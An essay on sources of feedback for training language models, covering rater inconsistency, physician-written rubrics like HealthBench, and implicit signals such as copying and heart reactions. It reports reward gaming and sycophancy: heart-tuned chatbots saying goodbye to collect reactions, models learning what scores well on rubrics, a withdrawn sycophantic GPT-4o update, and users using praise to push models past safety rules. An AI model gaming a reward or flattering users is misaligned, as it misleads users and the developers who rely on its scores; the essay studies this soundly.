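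A wins in all three cases, so a developer who only needs to pick one reply could ignore the difference. But people without an opinion may not split evenly between the replies. Suppose 28 of the 46 people with an opinion prefer B and 18 prefer A, while 85% of the other 54 choose A because it is longer. A wins with 64 votes, even though most people with an opinion preferred B.

### Contradictory scores in two datasets

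Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types. They would exclude non-attitudes, which come from raters with no preference, or give them less weight. A constructed preference carries some information, but a different wording or setting might have produced a different answer, so they recommend improving the question. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the reply or the scale, and the developer should fix the task or screen the raters. Only a genuine preference is a proper target for training, and even that may not be fully settled.

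They looked for these types in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in each person's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

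Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, people scored several replies to the same prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed, and the person may have thought one was better. PRISM's slider also didn't show the score, so a 15-point gap might come from dragging the slider slightly further.

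The PRISM figure is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the same paper. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. Even if every consistent pair had a gap of almost 15 points, the inconsistent pairs would have to average more than 58 for the overall average to reach 23.7. In an appendix, they report a rate of about 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, using a much larger pool of pairs, but don't explain the difference.

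PluriHarms has only seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them the difference ought to affect the score. In one pair, both prompts ask about self-injury, but only one says that the person wants to avoid the risks. A stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and cases where someone scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. This lowers the rate from 35.7% to 11.6%.

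The three pairs of equivalent prompts are a better test. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across all raters, the first wording averaged 80 and the second 65, so adding more raters would not remove the effect. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software produced almost as many large gaps, but their averages were 48 and 49, so those inconsistencies mostly cancelled out. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone else might see a real difference between the reactor requests.

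To find out what kind of ratings produced the gaps, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. One person who typed "Hello" scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave both 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. A reply that only repeated the user's prompt got 47 and 1. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

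We can infer little about ratings in general from these proportions, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for having a large gap. They don't report how many identical pairs got similar scores, so we can't calculate how common the problem is. The content was also rather trivial. Eighteen cases were greetings, thanks and the like, eight were factual questions, and only four involved contested values, the paper's main concern. The result also follows partly from how the researchers defined the category. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any plausible preference about the exchange, so it isn't surprising that all the greetings ended up in that category.

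Some of the repeats may not have happened on separate occasions. Few people would type the prompt "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled" twice, for example. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side, so in some cases a person may have scored two identical replies on one screen. Scoring them differently would still be odd, but it wouldn't be a change of mind over time.

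Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's scores varied. They then drew panels of five raters and compared the majority verdicts of the more consistent half with those of everyone. None of this analysis uses repeated prompts. They report 17 flipped labels in an appendix but don't give a total.

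The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes harm ratings too permissive. But on this measure, someone who treats every question about hacking as dangerous counts as more consistent than someone who distinguishes between a security student and a thief, even though the second person may well be the better judge. Most raters' scores also varied less within a theme than chance would predict, so the scores did carry information.

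The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one. In OpenAI's summarisation project, leaving out low-confidence ratings made the reward model worse, which is discouraging. The PluriHarms result shows at most that the choice of raters can affect the labels, not which labels are right.

### Asking the same people again

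Few large preference datasets include repeated questions, but some recent studies do. Of these, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has the ratings most like those in ordinary RLHF. Participants compared two replies to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of cases (34 of 46) where they had first called the reply "much better", and in 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it only "slightly better".

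Participants could also say that the replies were about the same, which they did 18% of the time in the main dataset. Someone answering at random at that rate would pick the same reply again only 41% of the time, compared with the 58.6% observed. Some of the mismatches may also be changes from a preference to a tie. The sample is so small that the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but the researchers took it seriously enough to use only the strong preferences for training and testing their reward model. A language model had selected the pairs in this sample because their replies differed substantially, so nearly identical text is unlikely to explain the mismatches.

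A much larger study used moral choices instead of chatbot replies. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years of life gained, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs, and six pairs came up twice, with the patients and features in a new order each time. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks and passed all the attention checks.

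On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The 68% agreement figure measures how often two answers from the same person match. If everyone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, which is also 68%. At 6%, the probability is 89%. So people were about as inconsistent on the hardest kidney choices as the ten participants were on chatbot replies, and considerably steadier on the easiest. Seven of the eight features favoured the same patient in the easy pairs, while the features split four to four in the hardest.

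Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well that person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, which suggests some real drift as well as random variation. Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. This could be fatigue, which would make the earlier answers better training data, or people could have been working out what they thought, which would make the later ones better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, because nobody recorded why people changed.

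People can give stable answers even when they disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar pairs of replies were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the replies in reverse order, and every repeated score was within one point of the original. Different raters agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic on the same scale as kappa) of 0.33 for similarity of meaning. A one-point tolerance is generous, and judging similarity isn't the same as stating a preference. But the result shows why developers shouldn't take disagreement between people as a sign that each of them is answering at random.

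### Defending a choice one didn't make

Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from an early Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, this was the reply they had rejected. Participants pointed out the error in only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never did.

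In one case, a participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that discussed a link with the planet Venus. The page then presented the other reply as their choice. It said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. In the original experiment, published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

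The website recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap didn't make any rating wrong. The participant who praised the wrong explanation, for example, had already chosen the better one. Real rating tasks don't swap people's answers, and Wu didn't ask anyone to make the same comparison twice, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many ratings are unstable. People could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten the details of a text they had read once and had no need to remember.

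Many participants probably remembered more than the headline figure suggests. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In another 35.5%, it was vague enough to fit either ("Good response. I like it"). It clearly drew on the swapped reply in only 21%. Nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed and assumed the website had made a mistake, or thought it wasn't worth mentioning. Wu argues that it makes no difference to a developer whether people fail to notice or stay silent, since the data look the same. Wu's point would matter if a software fault mixed up the replies, but it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary.

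The experiment is more worrying for developers who collect written reasons along with ratings, because a fluent reason may have little to do with how the person chose. Other research on choice blindness gives better evidence that preferences are constructed. In later experiments with faces, which Wu cites, people who had accepted a swap later favoured the face they had originally rejected. If being told that they chose a face could make people prefer it, their original preference can't have been very firm.

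### Carelessness, noise and easy comparisons

Inattention could explain much of this inconsistency, in which case the remedy would be better pay, clearer instructions and more checks. A rater who skims a reply may give it 47 the first time and 1 after reading it properly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. The kidney study also found substantial inconsistency after excluding everyone who failed a check. People who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent, even after accounting for how difficult they found the choice, whereas we would expect the opposite if raters were simply careless. Still, attention checks only catch people who have stopped reading altogether, so lapses probably explain some of the remaining inconsistency.

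Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a reward model could treat unstable answers as noise and fit the data by learning how reliable each rater is and how difficult each comparison is. But they argue that a random answer and a steady response to misleading wording need different treatment, even if both appear as noise. They also accept that some unstable answers are worth using. If a person chooses A in 75% of settings, that is a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable.

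When each person answers a question only once, a model has to estimate their reliability from how often they agree with other people. Someone with unusual but consistent tastes may then look careless, and their ratings will get less weight. Repeating questions would help to distinguish consistent raters from careless ones, but it costs money and produces no new comparisons.

Average ratings can be very stable even when individuals' ratings aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot replies, randomly split its ratings into two halves and estimated the overall preferences from each. The estimates' reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that another sample of similar people would give much the same results, but not that the raters had thought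 about the question, because a shared tendency to choose the longer reply would be just as reproducible. With enough raters, all three groups in the 73% example would give the same stable average.

The best defence of ratings is that people are fairly consistent when one option is clearly better, as the easy kidney choices suggest. People prefer a correct recipe to one that leaves out the flour, for example, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that many RLHF comparisons probably involve stable preferences because one option is clearly better.

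Developers can't rely on most comparisons being that easy, though. When both replies come from the same model or closely related ones, they will often be similar in quality, and more so as the model improves. If the replies are equally good, it hardly matters which one a rater picks, as long as raters don't consistently decide close comparisons by length or flattery.

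## The case for expert ratings and written standards

Asking someone the same question twice can show that their preference is stable, but not that they know enough to judge the answer. A rater with no medical training might choose the reply with the wrong drug dose every time because it is better written. One remedy is to use raters with the relevant knowledge. Another is to train a model to meet standards that suit its role and that people could endorse, instead of treating preferences as the target. The two often go together, because someone has to write the standards, and in medicine that will usually be a doctor. But a doctor's ratings can be mere preferences too, so hiring experts doesn't settle what a model should aim for.

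### When a rater needs to know more

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what job their raters are doing. Raters may be extending the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They may be giving evidence, for example about whether a claim is true. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves because they represent the public. The job of InstructGPT's contractors was mostly to extend OpenAI's judgement, and OpenAI counted it against applicants if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

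Coyne thinks the raters' job should depend on the question. Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a developer should look for raters who know about drugs and can treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Whether a joke is offensive depends on a community's standards, so a representative sample is usually the best guide, and disagreement within it is part of the answer. On some questions, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing independent could settle the matter. Coyne would leave such decisions to a representative group, but would generally let the company choose its chatbot's tone of voice.

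Many rating tasks mix these questions. A rater choosing the more "helpful" reply may not know whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the public's, and Coyne suspects this partly explains why raters so often disagree. The proposed remedy is to collect separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and offensiveness, with raters chosen differently for each. The developer then has to decide how much each quality should count. Coyne accepts this but points out that any single reward already contains such a weighting, even if unstated.

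### Preferences as evidence of something else

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as a target even when the person is well informed. They argue that people usually prefer things for reasons, such as one reply being more honest or kinder, and that a reward model loses the reason when it turns the choice into a score. A single score also implies that a person would always trade honesty for kindness at some rate. People often have no such rate, and find two options hard to compare without being indifferent between them. A slight improvement to one option often doesn't settle the choice, though it would if they were indifferent.

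A rating also judges a particular kind of goodness. A rater who judges how well a reply follows instructions hasn't judged whether it is good for the user overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily weigh one consideration against another. They object to using such rewards for a general assistant that helps someone with many parts of their life over several years.

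A person's preferences change over time. When they change because the person has learned something, a developer can aim for what the person would want when better informed, which is close to the considered judgement described earlier. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or an addictive environment. In those cases neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed, so preferences alone can't determine which to satisfy. A system that tries to satisfy preferences might also do so by making the user want things that are easier to provide. Some preferences are unacceptable however stable they are. The usual theory of rational choice requires only that preferences be consistent, and a cruel person's preferences can meet that requirement.

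Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the standard must come from outside the user's preferences, and look for it in the system's role. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and leaves hard choices to them instead of pretending one option is best. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and won't harm other people on their behalf. Ratings would still be useful as evidence of how people apply standards like these. Much of RLHF already works this way, since developers ask raters which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless.

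Developers still have to ask people what a good assistant would do, but the same person can answer that question differently from the question of which reply they prefer. Someone may enjoy flattery and still agree that a good assistant wouldn't flatter them. (In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.) Treating ratings as evidence of what a good assistant would do, rather than as the target itself, also gives a developer grounds to overrule them when better evidence is available.

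Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when a model serves many people, everyone affected should negotiate its standards. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. The copyright holders also have a claim, which a majority vote would leave out, and they might deserve a veto.

People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can use different systems where nobody else is affected, and that general principles are easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome. They also suggest that developers could use the standards people would agree on if they negotiated. This has the same weakness as considered judgement, because nobody can observe the hypothetical agreement and a company may end up deciding what everyone would have said. Principles can also be easy to agree on because they are vague, in which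 case people disagree again when they have to apply them.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

Rubrics can turn expert judgement into a score without an expert reading every answer. OpenAI released a prominent example, HealthBench, in May 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Some of the conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

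Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. A grader model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the most points a reply could earn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

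The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a version of the test that others can run, includes a reply that explains insulin treatment to a patient. Physicians gave 5 points for explaining why the patient needs insulin. The other three criteria below are hypothetical, as are the two replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains why the patient needs insulin | +5 | Met | Met |
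| Explains how to recognise and treat low blood sugar | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Asks what other medicines the patient takes | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Says that the patient can stop insulin on feeling better | −9 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 13/20 = 65% | 12/20 = 60% |

If reply A also told the patient to stop insulin once they felt better, it would lose 9 points and score 20%. A reply that gave only this advice would score −45%, but a model's published average can't fall below zero. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that, for this reason, almost every method tested with small models got zero on HealthBench's hardest questions.

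Because the points are added together, a reply can make up for a serious omission by doing well elsewhere. ClinConsensus uses a threshold instead. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deducts 5 points for failing one of its safety criteria but only 1 for a formatting criterion. Averaging across conversations can also hide failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance on HealthBench fell by a third in the worst case.

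Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that OpenAI had collected to check the grader, usually from two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, their kappa works out at about 0.36, compared with roughly 0.45 for InstructGPT's contractors. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but medical training doesn't guarantee high agreement.

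The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. The measure is macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying the criteria that a reply meets and those it misses. A grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but score only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

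Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases with missing information or ambiguous wording, compared with 13% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical and 13% where there was no uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the rest came from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments.

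### Training on rubrics and specifications

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward model's $r(x,y)$ in RLHF with a weighted score on a rubric written for each prompt. If the rubric has a single criterion, such as matching a known solution, the method becomes ordinary training on an automatically checkable reward.

Unlike a comparison, a rubric lets a grader give both replies low scores when both are dangerous. It also records why a reply lost points. Once an expert has written a rubric, a grader can apply it to any number of new replies, including those from later models.

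Recent results are encouraging, at least on the tests researchers chose. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two projects, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, in which training on rubrics written by language models improved HealthBench scores. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining checkable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. However, rubric scores may rise after training on rubrics partly because the model has learned what tends to score well on them. *When Rubrics Fail* also cites evidence that optimising rubric rewards can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

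A rubric usually covers one prompt or one type of task. Some developers also write specifications for a model's behaviour in general, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then trains on the revisions. Reinforcement learning follows, using AI feedback based on the same principles.

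The developer writes the principles, but the language model interprets them. Coyne notes that the model's understanding of "harmful" comes from the text it was trained on, which may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or some mixture. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses the principles instead. Coyne also cites a 2024 study in which training on AI rankings did about as well as RLHF or better on benchmarks. This suggests that a language model can do the raters' work, but not that a given set of principles is good. Publishing the principles at least lets outsiders read them and object, which they can't do with confidential instructions to raters.

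### What the criteria miss

Experts are expensive and far less numerous than users. HealthBench's physicians each had to cover about 19 conversations, and a general-purpose model also gets questions about law, plumbing and tax. Language models can write rubrics much more cheaply, as in OpenRubrics and RubricHub, but Farrow and colleagues note that expert-written rubrics tend to be better.

Even experts can't list everything that might go wrong. To test how much this matters, Farrow and colleagues took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model, which had not seen the rubric, insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. They then scored both versions. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis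 or how the patient was managed.

Ties were the most common result on all three medical benchmarks tested. If a tie counts as half a win, the original answer beat the version with the error 60% of the time on HealthBench, where chance is 50%. On HealthBench Professional, a later test with only about two criteria per question, the result was close to chance. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed these were serious. In the insulin example, reply A could recommend ten times the right dose and still score 65%, because none of the criteria mentions the dose.

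The experiment shows that an answer can score well on a rubric and still contain a dangerous error, although the errors were artificial and the original answers may have contained mistakes of their own. It isn't an argument for going back to lay ratings, because a rater without medical training might easily miss a wrong dose too.

More specific criteria help if someone can anticipate the error. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria for the types of error they had inserted, the grader caught 91% of the fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated. For pairs that had tied, they then tried looking up each claim in an answer. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were wrong, so it is hard to say how useful the method would be in practice.

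The grader can make mistakes even with the right criterion. Farrow and colleagues repeated part of the HealthBench experiment with two other graders. Ties were still the most common result, but the graders differed noticeably, especially on general criteria that left them to decide what was medically correct. Specific criteria reduce this problem because they state which fact the grader should look for.

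Graders may also favour long answers, and *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a HealthBench Professional score that corrects for length. The evidence is mixed, since *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* found almost no correlation between length and HealthBench score among its small models. But length could matter more when comparing models with doctors. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI said at the benchmark's release that models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to its examples. In WHBench, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500, and a short answer has less room to meet 11 criteria.

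### Who chooses the experts

Choosing experts and weights also involves value judgements. If the physicians had given 6 points rather than 8 for explaining low blood sugar, reply B would have beaten reply A by 12/18 to 11/18. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another, and derives its own criteria from published clinical guidelines.

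HealthBench Professional's criteria mostly agree with medical guidelines. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model, with some manual checking, to compare all 1,135 criteria with the relevant guidance. Of the 985 that were about medicine, the guidance supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. A contradiction doesn't prove a criterion wrong, since a guideline may be out of date or may not fit an unusual patient. Experts also write the guidelines, so relying on them mostly leaves the choice of experts to the bodies that issue them.

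That choice also depends on the country. ClinConsensus was designed around Chinese clinical practice because HealthBench doesn't cover Chinese guidelines, and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a clinician-reviewed adaptation of HealthBench for Japan. *MDIA* (2026) raises the concern that a company has a conflict of interest when it both sells models and issues the test. OpenAI published its criteria, so other people can check them, but it still chose the physicians and the questions.

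Defenders of expert ratings can reply that a developer makes value judgements no matter who does the rating, and that written criteria make those judgements easier to find and dispute. Defenders can also limit what the experts decide. The 150 non-medical criteria concerned matters such as formatting and asking for more context, and physicians have no special authority over how a patient prefers to have things explained. Under Coyne's proposal, doctors could judge whether the medical content is correct while patients judge the explanation. The developer would still have to decide what to do when patients prefer an explanation that leaves out the side effects.

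## The case for learning from what users do

Lay and expert ratings both depend on asking somebody. The alternative, treating users' behaviour as a revealed preference, comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study preferences through people's choices, without assuming anything about what goes on in their heads. If someone buys apples when they could have afforded pears, the purchase reveals a preference for apples. The theory requires consistency, so the same person shouldn't buy pears next week if they could still afford apples.

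A programmer who pastes a chatbot's answer into a project needs the code to work, whereas a paid rater gets the same fee whichever answer they pick. Users also bring their own tasks, can number in the millions, and don't have to be hired. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a project at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of its users.

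Unlike Samuelson's shopper, who can see both the apples and the pears, a chatbot user usually sees only one answer, so copying it doesn't show that the user would have chosen it over another. Companies can partly get around this with an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model and compare how the groups behave.

### Which signals there are

Ratings given during use, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, are the most deliberate signals, but they are rare. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users leave them. Users who edit a draft or ask for a change aren't trying to rate anything, but they often show specifically what was wrong. Copying is a vaguer signal, and mouse movements are vaguer still, since most people don't know they could count as feedback.

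Return visits and payment are deliberate decisions that take the user's time or money, but they concern the whole product. One month's subscription might cover hundreds of answers, and the company can't tell which of them persuaded the user to renew.

Most of these signals have more than one explanation. Someone who asks a follow-up question may be interested or confused, and someone who leaves may have found what they needed or given up.

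### What it means when nobody copies an answer

Most answers get no signal at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat this as a missing-data problem. They use the potential-outcome framework from statistics, which separates what a researcher observes from what is true of a person but hidden. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user likes an answer and 0 if not, and let $T$ be 1 if the user is disposed to act on it by copying. The company sees only

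$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

A user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to copy answers they like. If they don't copy it, they may still have liked it, they may have disliked it but would have copied a better one, or they may have disliked it and been unlikely to copy anything.

Suppose people ask how to turn down a wedding invitation. Answer A gives advice on what to say, and 80% of users like it, but only 5% of the users who like it copy it. Answer B is a rather stiff message that users can send as is. Only 50% like it, but 12% of those copy it.

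| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like it and copy it | 4% | 6% |
| Like it but don't copy it | 76% | 44% |
| Don't like it | 20% | 50% |

If the company counts every uncopied answer as disliked, its reward model will score B higher, however much data it collects.

Wang and colleagues train two models together. One estimates the probability $y$ that a user likes an answer, and the other estimates the probability $t$ that they act. When a user doesn't copy an answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

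$$\Pr(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

The probability that a user liked an uncopied answer is 0.76/0.96, or 79%, for A and 0.44/0.94, or 47%, for B. Each uncopied A therefore counts as 79% liked and 21% disliked. Adding the copies back gives 80% for A and 50% for B, which correctly ranks A above B.

This depends on having the right values of $y$ and $t$, which can't be determined from the copy rate alone. A rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users like the answer and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 80% of those copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the estimated probabilities are already correct. In practice, the two models have to separate liking from copying using patterns across many answers. The default version also had an advantage because it was built on an existing reward model, although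 the method worked with ordinary language models too.

The method also assumes that, for a given answer, whether a user likes it is independent of whether they act on it, and that copying an answer always means approving of it. But a user might copy broken code into another chatbot to get it fixed.

Wang and colleagues took three datasets of explicit ratings, simulated users copying some of the well-rated answers, and tested whether their method could recover the ratings. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the method explained 52% of the variation in ratings, compared with 15% when they counted every uncopied answer as disliked. Its advantage was largest when few of the liked answers were copied, which is encouraging because real signals are rare. But in the simulation, only well-rated answers were copied, so real logs would be a harder test.

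### Training on heart reactions

Han and colleagues used real reactions from users of Meta's chatbot, who can hold down on a message and choose a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after they started. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The comparison adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts would make anyone stay, because people who are enthusiastic about chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

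The reward model was trained on a million conversations, a tenth of which had a heart reaction. All the others counted as negative examples, which is the shortcut Wang and colleagues warn against. Even so, the model predicted heart reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the correlation between the reward model's average score and the measured change in heart reactions was 0.95. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests it should have refused.

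The researchers then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
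| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 100 hearts to 128 per 100,000 messages. The true figure for the smaller increase, reported as 9.7%, could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues describe the largest loss of helpfulness as 16%, but the gap of 0.25 between the scores is more informative. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it suggests that raters would choose the untuned version's answer about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but it matters for a product with so many users.

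The tuned models' goodbyes are an example of over-optimisation. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. One of the tuned models replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The model with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row when a user typed gibberish. Both tuned models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before tuning.

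Hearts seem to measure warmth more than anything else. The tuned models became more cheerful without writing longer replies, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues accept that the heart score would put too much weight on tone if used alone. Retention was much of the reason for choosing hearts, but the A/B test didn't measure whether people came back more often.

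### Learning from what users say next

Follow-up messages contain more detail than a heart reaction. If a user writes "Could you label the y-axis?", the chart was probably missing something they wanted. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such messages in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the Arena website, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats.

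Liu and colleagues counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake (with or without a correction) and asking for missing information. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. The team used GPT-4o-mini to label the full collections, but it was much less reliable. In conversations the researchers had labelled completely, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

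Many of the LMSYS users who praised an answer were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and they used praise to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to prompts that had drawn a complaint, either from the prompt alone or with the complaint in view. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen prompts. The tests were MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

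| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

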